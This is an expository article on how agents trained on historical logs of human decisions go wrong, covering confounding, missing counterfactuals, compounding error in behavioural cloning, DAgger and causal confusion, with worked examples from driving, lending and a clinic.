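# What agents learn wrongly from historical records of human decisions

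## What a record of decisions contains and what it leaves out

Hospitals, banks, courts and airlines keep records of what their staff decided and, often, of what happened afterwards. A loan file holds the applicant's income and debts, the officer's decision and, if the loan was approved, the repayments. A car with a camera and a steering sensor records the road and the driver's steering many times a second. Developers train artificial agents on such records mainly to avoid trial and error, since a hospital cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on its patients. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) lists driving, lending and medical treatment as fields where such trials are costly, dangerous or infeasible. However, the records omit a good deal, and agents can learn the wrong things from them.

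A log (or "records") is a fixed dataset of past situations, the decisions people made in them and, sometimes, what followed. In a table of loan decisions, for example, each row has a situation *s* (what the file shows about the applicant), an action *a* (approve or refuse) and an outcome *y* (repaid or defaulted). When one decision leads to another, as in driving or treating a chronic illness, each row also includes the next situation, and researchers usually express how good the result was as a single number, the reward.

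Even the outcomes that are recorded need careful interpretation. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes, so the recorded outcome is often a proxy for the one that matters. Hospitals, for example, record costs because they bill for care. One widely used tool for enrolling patients in extra care predicted costs as a measure of medical need. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because barriers kept them from getting care.

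### Two ways to learn from a log

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. A bus driver who skips a stop whenever nobody is waiting and nobody has rung the bell is following a policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines a policy more narrowly, as a rule that maps states to actions. The version with probabilities suits human decisions better, since two loan officers with the same file may well disagree. The notation π(*a* | *s*) means the probability that policy π gives to action *a* in situation *s*.

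The people whose decisions were logged also chose their actions by a policy, called the behaviour policy, though usually nobody wrote it down. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) allows for more than one behaviour policy in the same log. For example, a year of loan decisions mixes the habits of every officer on the staff.

Imitation learning trains an agent to choose as the people in the log chose. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. The usual objective is to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) across the rows of the log, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action *a* in situation *s*. The method doesn't use outcomes, so it works on logs that have none. Shao counts simplicity as its main advantage, since it requires neither a reward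 nor any knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. However, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that behavioural cloning assumes an expert produced the data, whereas offline reinforcement learning can also make use of mediocre decisions.

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log, with no new trials, to learn a policy meant to get better outcomes than the recorded decisions did. Chen and colleagues state the aim as finding, with high probability, a policy π whose average total reward, V(π), falls short of the best attainable by no more than a chosen margin. Poor decisions in the log can help, since a loan that went unpaid is informative about loans of that kind. Improving on the recorded decisions is more ambitious than cloning them, because a better policy has to depart from the recorded actions somewhere, while a cloned policy only has to reproduce them.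 The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly describes the field as one of making and answering "what if" questions.

A log of human decisions omits the outcomes that other decisions would have had, much of what people knew when they decided, and the cases that never reached a recorded decision or result. It also contains very little about rare situations and actions.

### What would have happened otherwise

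A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the decision-maker had taken a different action in the same case. Someone who took the train this morning will never find out how long the drive would have taken. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome if the decision-maker acts and Y(0) for the outcome if not. Both are defined for every case, but the log records only the one that matches the action taken. This is called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Adding rows does not supply the missing outcomes, because each new row lacks one too.

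Some decisions do not need the missing entry. Liu and colleagues retell a parable about a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs only a forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. A physician choosing a drug needs more than a forecast, because the drug is supposed to change the outcome. For decisions like the physician's, an analyst can at best estimate averages, such as the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over many patients, by comparing patients who received the drug with patients who did not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike in whatever affects the outcome. A randomised trial arranges this by design, but in a log, people had reasons for giving the drug to some patients and not others.

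### What the person knew

Those reasons are often missing from the log. A hidden confounder is something missing from the log that influenced both the decision and another recorded quantity, such as the outcome. Shao gives the example of airline tickets, whose fares and sales both rise in the holiday season. In a log that doesn't record the season, higher fares appear to bring in more passengers. The confounder can also be something that no form has a box for, such as a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour.

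"Hidden" here means hidden from the agent. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes some physicians who prescribe without access to a patient's DNA and others who have access and use it. If an agent is trained on the second group's prescriptions without the DNA, its log is confounded, even though those physicians had that information.

The probability of an outcome can depend on whether an action was observed or set from outside. P(*y* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *y* among cases where people were seen to take action *a*. P(*y* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *y* when something outside the situation sets the action to *a*. Formally, do(*a*) replaces the mechanism that chose the action with the fixed value *a* and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so the action no longer carries information about what a person choosing it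 would have known. For example, seeing strangers carry umbrellas is decent evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not change the chance of rain.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two quantities side by side for the average outcome, with *u* for the hidden confounder:

Seeing: E[*y* | *s*, *a*] = Σ over *u* of E[*y* | *s*, *a*, *u*] × P(*u* | *s*, *a*)

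Setting: E[*y* | *s*, do(*a*)] = Σ over *u* of E[*y* | *s*, *a*, *u*] × P(*u* | *s*)

The average outcome in cases where people chose an action differs from the average when the action is set regardless of hidden conditions only in how those conditions are weighted. If people choose the action mostly under certain conditions, the first average gives those conditions extra weight. The second weights each condition by how often it occurs overall.

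In an invented example, half of the airline's weeks are busy and half are quiet. At the high fare, a flight sells 180 seats in a busy week and 80 in a quiet one. At the low fare, it sells 200 and 100, so the high fare always reduces sales by 20 seats. The staff charge the high fare in 80% of busy weeks and 20% of quiet ones, and the log does not show which weeks were busy. Average sales in the log are 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 80 = 160 for high-fare weeks and 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120 for low-fare weeks. If the staff set the fare regardless of whether the week was busy, average sales would be 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 80 = 130 at the high fare and 150 at the low fare.

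The log generally does not reveal whether a confounder is present. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proves that situations, actions and outcomes alone cannot show whether people used private information to target an action that makes a difference. The proof gives two different causal models that generate exactly the same data. In an invented example, an adviser sends 50 of 100 students to tutoring and 40 of them pass, while 20 of the other 50 pass. The adviser may have tossed a coin, in which case tutoring raised the pass rate from 40% to 80%, or may have picked motivated students, 60% of whom would have passed anyway, in which case tutoring added only 20 points. The log would be the same in both cases. The study used advisers' written notes on meetings with students as evidence of how the advisers actually chose.

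Extra data of the right kind can sometimes separate the effect of the decision from that of the confounder. An instrumental variable is something that shifts the decision but is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the decision. Shao's example is the price of fuel, which pushes fares up or down whether or not it is a holiday and affects ticket sales only through the fare. If sales fall when fuel becomes more expensive, the fall is due to the fare. These conditions are hard to meet, and the log alone is not enough to establish all of them. If fuel prices jumped during a recession, for instance, fewer people would travel for reasons unrelated to fares. Shao's method also assumes that the confounder raises or lowers the outcome by the same amount whatever the action.

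### Cases that never entered, and things that hardly occur

A bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A court that detains a defendant before trial cannot observe whether the defendant would have turned up. In both cases the record has a row for the person, but the outcome is blank because of the decision. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are recorded only for cases that people decided one particular way. People who never applied for a loan, perhaps because they expected a refusal, have no row.

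A log can also be complete for every case that came up and still have poor coverage, meaning that it contains few of the situations and actions the new policy would produce. A cook's notebook with two hundred entries on pasta and one on fish is of little use to someone planning a fish restaurant. Studies of cause and effect commonly require overlap, meaning that in every kind of situation that occurs, people must have taken each action with a probability above some fixed positive number. Chen and colleagues use a weaker requirement that concerns only the best policy. For each pair of situation and action, they divide the share of the time the best policy would spend on it by that pair's share of the log. The largest of these ratios is their coefficient, C*.

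If there is only one situation and people chose the best action in 1 row out of 50, C* is 50. The coefficient cannot fall below 1. A value near 1 means that the log looks much like an expert's work, and Chen and colleagues note that imitating the expert may then be enough. In their analysis, the number of rows sufficient to learn a policy of a given quality grows in proportion to C*. If people never took an action that the best policy needs, C* is infinite, and, as Steier puts it, consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

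Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the log and those the agent encounters when it acts for itself. Someone who learned the way to work from the passenger seat has seen only the correct route, so one wrong turn puts them on unfamiliar streets. Shift is closely related to coverage, but coverage can fail even when no decision affects the next, because the log lacks examples of an action. Shift can also build up over a sequence of decisions, because each action helps determine the next situation.

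### The clinic example

In an invented example, a clinic treats 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 of them severely ill and 500 mildly ill. It has a strong treatment and a weak one. The doctors see how severe each case is, but they record only which treatment each patient received and whether the patient died.

| Severity (not in the log) | Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
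| Severe | Strong | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Severe | Weak | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Mild | Strong | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Mild | Weak | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| All patients | | 1,000 | 129 | 12.9% |

The doctors' behaviour policy is to give the strong treatment to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Severity is the hidden confounder, since it influences both the choice of treatment and the chance of death. We assume that nothing else influences both, and that chance decided which treatment equally ill patients got. Within each group, the death rates in the table are therefore the same as they would be if we set the treatment ourselves, so P(death | severe, do(strong)) is 0.20 and P(death | severe, do(weak)) is 0.40. The strong treatment halves the death rate in both groups.

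Each patient involves a single decision, and the log has an outcome for all 1,000. Under the doctors' own policy, 129 of them die.

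## Situations that competent people never get into

In the clinic example, giving one patient the wrong treatment does not change who comes in next. But when a driver steers slightly too far left, the car is closer to the kerb a moment later, and the driver has to choose again from there. Good drivers seldom get that close, so a log of good driving has many hours of staying in the lane and hardly any of getting back into it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the same gap in robotics, where ordinary demonstrations rarely include states that a robot needs to recover from.

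An agent that copies such a log still makes small errors. If an error takes it towards the kerb, the camera shows a view that is rare in the log, and the agent's next choice is more likely to be wrong. That choice can take it even further from anything in the log. Researchers call this compounding error, a distribution shift that the agent causes by its own actions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect in a kart-racing game. A person steered laps of a track that floats in space, and a simple model learned to predict the joystick position from the image on the screen. Training on more of the person's laps did not make the model's kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and included little about how to get back from the edge. The researchers also trained a model to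 play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle, because the program had never been in that position, and training on more of the program's play did not help.

### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). J(π) is the average total loss under policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert gets into, averaged over the *T* steps. Developers can estimate ε from log data held out of training.

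The argument is short if the expert always chooses the same way in the same situation:

1. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in the situations that the expert would be in, so ε describes its chance of error.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement in *T* steps is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is ε*T*.
3. After a disagreement the learner may be somewhere the log does not cover, and ε gives no information about what it does there. At worst it pays 1 at every step, or *T* in total.
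4. The average extra cost is therefore at most ε*T* × *T*.

In symbols, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + ε*T*².

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step over *T* = 100 steps, the learner has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, and leaving it adds at most 100 bad steps. The average number of extra bad steps is therefore at most 0.001 × 100² = 10. If errors did not compound, and the learner recovered after one bad step each time, the average would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

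The worst case of 10 bad steps occurs when all the risk falls on the first step, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong and all 100 steps bad if that happens. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, and every step after the first error is bad, the learner averages about 4.9 bad steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that to about 18.8, so the growth is still close to quadratic. For a single decision, *T* is 1 and the bound is ε, which is why errors do not compound in the clinic.

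### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to collect expert decisions in the situations that the learner reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a model learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The model performs the task, and the developers record every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
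3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the model that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the model no longer fell off the track. A similar quantity of ordinary laps had made no difference, so the improvement came from which situations were labelled.

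Ross and colleagues also showed that if a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, then with the same 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

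Compounding errors also matter less when the learner's earlier choices have little influence on what it sees. In a handwriting test, models read words one letter at a time, with their previous guess as a small part of the input. Models given ordinary training got 83.6% of letters right, and those trained with DAgger got 85.5%.

DAgger takes a lot of expert time. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) points out that even the versions in which people step in only when necessary require repeated monitoring and correction, which is hard to keep up across many tasks. The method also needs a place where the learner can make mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) notes that for safety-critical systems, access to an interactive expert or a simulator is often too expensive or impossible.

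A hospital's old records do not contain the situations that a new agent would create, and the doctors who made the entries may have left long ago. Even if a current doctor agreed to label the correct action in those situations, someone would first have to let a half-trained agent treat patients. A simulator can replace the patients only if it is accurate in situations that nobody has recorded.

Some recordings can be altered to provide a few examples of recovering from mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes how the developers of PilotNet, an early driving network, added artificially shifted and rotated camera views to their training data. A shifted view looks like the view from a car that has drifted, and the steering that would bring the car back can be calculated from geometry. A loan file has no equivalent geometry from which to calculate a correction.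 Another method, DART, adds noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to keep correcting small deviations. It can't be applied to an existing archive.

### When copying holds up over a long task

The bound of 2010 takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how often a cloned policy would depart from the expert at any point in a whole episode. They studied cloning with its usual objective, the sum of log π(*a* | *s*). For an expert who always chooses the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

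J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8*R* × log(2*N*/δ) / *n*.

In this formula, J is average total reward instead of cost, *R* is the largest total reward an episode can have, *N* is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among, and *n* is the number of recorded episodes. The formula does not include the number of steps, so with 1,000 candidates, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.0085 × *R* whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

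An error can do more damage in a longer episode, but a longer episode also contains more recorded actions that can reveal it. Suppose a candidate policy differs from the expert on 1 step in 1,000, at random. After 50 episodes of 100 steps, the chance that the policy still matches every recorded action is below 1%. If each episode has 1,000 steps, the chance falls that low after 5 episodes.

The result depends on three conditions:

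- One of the candidates must be the expert's own policy.
- The candidates must not become more complicated as the task gets longer. Using one network for all steps usually satisfies this, whereas learning a separate rule for each step does not.
- *R* must stay fixed. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the bound grows in proportion to *T*, which is still better than the square.

The condition about the expert's own policy is the hardest to trust with records of human decisions. People may have acted on something the log omits, so there may be no rule based on the recorded situation that reproduces their choices. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at some rate, the resulting loss can again grow with the square of *T* when every step can earn up to 1.

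Learning is also harder when the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same situation. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The number of episodes needed can also grow as *T*², and being able to question the expert does not always prevent this.

In the experiments, cloned policies for a simulated walking figure and for the Atari game BeamRider did no worse relative to the expert as episodes grew longer. But in both cases the expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the researchers knew that the learner could represent the expert's policy. The learner did get worse with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences called for a more complicated expert.

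### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A model can exactly copy a decision to approve or refuse a loan, but a steering angle is harder to match. If only exact matches count as correct, predicting 3.02 degrees when the driver chose 3.00 is an error, so a model's error rate can be 100% even though its predictions are excellent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the 2010 and 2024 results both rely on exact matching and so do not carry over to actions like steering.

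They proved that errors can then grow exponentially, even in some stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance would die away by itself. In the systems they constructed, any smooth policy whose randomness, if it has any, does not depend on the situation can have an error in operation over *T* steps on the order of 1.05^*T* times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2^*T* for any method that learns only from the log. The result for stable systems covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, so recording rewards does not solve the problem.

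A log of steady control does not show how the system responds once it is off course. In a simplified case, the system multiplies any deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1 at every step, and the log does not show which. If the learner adds a correction of *k* times the deviation, the next deviation is either *k* + 1.1 or *k* − 1.1 times the present one. Whatever *k* is, one of those factors has a size of at least 1.1, so in one of the two possible systems a deviation of 1 centimetre grows to at least 117 centimetres after 50 steps.

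In another test, on a stable system built from the proof, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error in operation rose. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system settled on its own.

Plain cloning can still keep the growth roughly linear in *T* if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path and certain smoothness and stability conditions hold. Action chunking also helped in the experiments. The model predicts several actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation, which gives it fewer chances to react wrongly to its own deviations. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better than ordinary cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies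 such changes to the policy and the data on the grounds that a different learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth.

The proofs concern the worst systems in a family, and many others are less difficult. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also has continuous actions, but its clones did no worse on longer walks.

### Corrective labels and recovery demonstrations in use

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human driving logs with corrective labels. They started from openpilot, a driver-assistance model in use on real roads, and tested it in 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from recordings. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route corridor.

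| Training | Scenes scoring zero | Left road or route | At-fault front collision | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| openpilot as shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| Further training on human logs | 91 | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| Corrective labels added | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

Much of the first improvement probably has little to do with recovery, since the shipped model could not follow a route through a junction and the new one could. For the last row, the researchers let successive versions of the model drive in simulation, as in DAgger. A program with access to the map labelled many of the situations they reached with a path that returned to the route within 2 to 3 seconds. It gave no path in some cases, including when the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off. The labels corrected steering but never included slowing down. Departures from the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions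 stayed at 15.

Gao and colleagues also added a penalty for passing too close to obstacles and road edges, but when they removed the corrective labels, performance fell almost to the level of training on logs. They had used the 433 scenes to choose their method, so the totals may overstate how well it performs. The system came third in a public competition that used a separate, private test.

A person can show a real robot directly how to recover from a failure. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, trained robots on four tasks in which a typical failure was a ring catching on the tip of a peg. Running the robots in repeated rounds, with people helping when they failed, raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. Separate recovery skills, such as pushing the stuck ring down, raised it to 87.5%. In one task, people had to step in on 87.5% of attempts in the first round and on none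 in the fourth.

A recording of a recovery usually includes the mistake that made it necessary. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the mistake as expert behaviour, because a model that copies the whole recording learns the mistake too. In *RaC* (2025), operators step in when failure looks imminent, move the robot back to a familiar position and demonstrate the rest of the subtask from there.

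Corrective labels can also teach the wrong behavior when the expert knows more than the learner. *VLX-Go* (2026) trained a robot to follow a target by camera, using labels from a program that had information the robot lacked. The robot learned to accelerate when nothing in its view justified it, and collisions rose sharply. *VLX-Go* then filtered the labels, keeping recovery examples in which the target still appeared in the robot's recent images.

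## Cues that accompany a decision but did not cause it

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on a clearly recorded cue that did not cause the decision. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two neural networks that learn to copy a driver. One receives the camera's whole view, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

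This is causal misidentification: relying on a cue that accompanies a decision instead of on what caused it. Many later papers call it causal confusion. The arrows below run from causes to effects:

- previous situation and action → people and traffic on the road now → driver's action now
- previous situation and action → brake light now

The brake light and the driver's braking go together in the log because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, when the driver was usually already braking. The light does not cause the driver to brake. But a network trained on the log can learn to brake only when the light is on. Once that network drives, the light reflects its own last action. If the car starts with the brake off, the light stays off and the network never brakes.

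Something similar can happen with a single decision. Suppose the doctors in the clinic example order a kidney test for all the patients who get the strong treatment and no others, and the log has a column for the test. A clone that relies on this column matches the doctors' choice in all 1,000 rows. But when a new patient comes in, nobody has ordered a test yet, so the clone always chooses the weak treatment. Out of 1,000 similar patients, 0.40 × 500 + 0.04 × 500 = 220 would die, compared with 129 under the doctors.

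The clinic's developers could avoid this by dropping every column that staff fill in after the decision. That doesn't work for the brake light, which was already on when the driver decided to keep braking.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the error

Rows held out of training come from the same driver, so the light goes with the braking there too.

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 video frames, a driver brakes 10 times for 100 frames each. The rule "brake if the car's brake light is on" is wrong only in the 20 frames where the driver starts or stops braking. It is therefore 99.8% accurate, and would score about the same on a held-out set. A rule based on the road that mispredicts the driver's action in 1% of frames is 99.0% accurate. Training therefore favours the brake-light rule, even though a car that follows it will miss all 10 occasions for braking, because the light comes on only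 after the car brakes.

An intervention would distinguish the two rules. If someone switched the light on or off by hand, the driver would brake as before, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)). De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches the expert's response to every intervention of this kind must have the right set of causes.

Statistical tests on the log are a poor way to tell which cues caused a decision. In MountainCar, a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action, in bits. The two real causes scored 0.377 and 0.707, and a nuisance input (the previous action) scored 0.654. They then measured how much information each input added once the previous situation and action were known, which is how standard methods look for causes.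 The real causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019, and the nuisance input fell to 0.027. All three scores were low because the previous situation and action almost entirely determined the current situation.

### More information and worse driving

To produce the error on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper (a one-legged hopping robot), they added it to the list of numbers describing the situation. In three Atari games, they drew it on the screen as a small symbol. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

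All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol predicted held-out actions better than the other network but played worse.

The researchers planted the cue in these tests, but a driving log can contain one already. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's recent path as an input:

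| | With history | Without history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the recorded actions better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The size of the difference in collisions is uncertain because the counts had standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. The table also doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse.

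### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these failures to one cue, the expert's previous action. A driver waiting at a red light holds the brake for many frames and then switches once to the accelerator. An agent that always repeats the driver's last action gets every frame right except the switch. When the agent drives, it repeats its own last action and never sets off. This is the copycat problem, which driving researchers also call the inertia problem.

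An agent can learn to rely on past actions even without a record of them, because two successive frames show how the car has just moved, and a network can infer the last action from that. Wen and colleagues expect this problem when both the expert's actions change slowly and the agent can recover past actions from its input.

They tested for copying by measuring how predictable the agent's actions were. They trained clones on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. For each task, they then trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. A smaller error means the actions are easier to predict from earlier ones.

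| Task (unit of error) | Error, expert's runs | Error, clone's runs | Expert's reward | Clone's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 1,780 | 293 |
| Humanoid (10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 4,963 | 565 |
| Reacher (10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.32 | −10 | −64 |
| Walker2d (10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 2,428 | 592 |
| HalfCheetah (10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 1,336 | 820 |

The error on the clone's runs was between 1/38 and 1/3 of the error on the expert's runs. It was also lower in the sixth task, Ant. Clones with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

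This is suggestive, but an agent that has fallen over for some other reason may also produce monotonous actions. In a more direct test in Hopper, Wen and colleagues tried to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features together with its current action. The error was 0.38 × 10⁻³, compared with 5.00 × 10⁻³ from the current action alone, so the features contained much additional information about the previous action. Some clones also failed as the explanation predicts. A walking figure kept its knee extended when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah agents never started moving.

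History was still useful in these tasks, because a single observation gave positions but no speeds. In five of the six tasks, clones given two observations did better than clones given one. Removing the history would therefore stop the copying but also deprive the agent of information it needs.

### Remedies that use only the log

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The first turns the observations into internal features from which the policy chooses its action. The second, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from those features, while the first learns to make that prediction fail. This training alone could remove information that the policy needs to choose well, so the adversary also receives the expert's current action. That action already gives the adversary whatever the previous and current actions have in common. Removing that information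 from the features therefore doesn't worsen the prediction.

The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. It raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, but only from 565 to 671 in Humanoid. The gain in tasks with camera images was not significant. The method needs no trials and no expert, but the developers must already know that the previous action is the misleading cue.

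*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the adversary by changing what the memory learns. One part of the network, the memory, receives the history and predicts how much the action will change from the last step to this one. A second part combines this memory with the current image and chooses the action. While a driver cruises or waits, the change is close to zero whatever the last action was, so storing the last action helps little with this prediction. The memory has to capture what causes a large change, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

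Another option is to give more weight to the frames in which the action changes. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when training will favour copying, which is that the share of frames copying gets wrong is smaller than the error of the policy that would actually perform best. In the invented braking log, copying gets 0.2% of frames wrong and watching the road gets 1% wrong, so training favours copying. If each of the 20 frames in which the action changes counts 50 times, the weighted error of copying rises to 1,000 / 10,980, or about 9%. The error of watching the road stays at 1% if its mistakes are spread evenly.

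To find those moments, the researchers train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. The frames where it does badly get more weight when they train the real policy. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with demonstrations from an automatic controller. The figures are the percentage of test drives completed in heavy traffic:

| Training | Car's speed given | Speed withheld |
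|---|---:|---:|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| With history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| With history, changes weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy received the car's speed, adding history made it worse, and weighting only brought it back to the level of a single image. Speed was probably most of the useful information in the earlier frames. When the policy did not receive the speed, history improved it and weighting improved it further. Randomly blanking out the earlier frames, an older remedy, gave 34.0% and 25.3%, about the same as plain training with history. DAgger, which asks the expert about situations the learner reaches, gave 35.2% and 28.3% after 120,000 queries.

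With speed as an input, the weighted policy drove better than the unweighted policy with history, but its average error on held-out frames was slightly higher. It was more accurate where the action changed and a little less accurate elsewhere. Too much weight on the changes caused some policies to drift out of their lane. Weighting could also make the policy worse if the log has many recording errors, because a wrongly recorded action looks like a sudden change.

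### Finding the causes by trial

If nobody knows which cue is misleading, an agent can try different sets of inputs. Each of the *n* inputs may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2^*n* possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network, which they call a graph-parameterised policy, to cover all of them. For each training example, they choose a random subset of the inputs, set the others to zero and give the network a list of the ones they kept. The same network can then act as a policy that uses only the road, only the brake light, or both.

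They then choose among these policies by running them in the task, a procedure they call targeted intervention:

1. Choose a subset of inputs and run the corresponding policy for one episode.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each input adds to the reward or takes away from it.
4. Choose the next subset at random, favouring inputs that seem to help, and repeat.
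5. At the end, keep the subset that the regression rates highest.

Suppose a policy scores 10 in test drives when it uses neither input, 10 with the brake light alone, 90 with the road alone and 30 with both. Policies that use the road average 60 and those that don't average 10, so the road's weight is +50. Policies that use the light average 20 and those that don't average 50, so the light's weight is −30. The method keeps the road and drops the light. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

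In MountainCar and Hopper, this approach found the true causes within tens of episodes. It improved results in all three Atari games and removed the effect of the added symbol in two. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

The other way to choose a subset is to ask the expert about the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, then keep the subset that best matches the answers. This took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But the method did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert only roughly predicts reward.

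Both searches rely on causes and nuisance cues arriving as separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. In Wen and colleagues' 2020 version of Hopper, where the agent receives only positions, the method scored 145, while plain cloning scored 293. Like DAgger, both searches also need trials in the task, which an old archive cannot provide.

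Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only at the start of each demonstration, setting the starting state at random before the expert takes over. The expert has not yet acted at that point, so a cue that only reflects the last action should not be correlated with the state. For each input, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically linked to both that input and the expert's next few actions. If none is, it hides the input from the learner.

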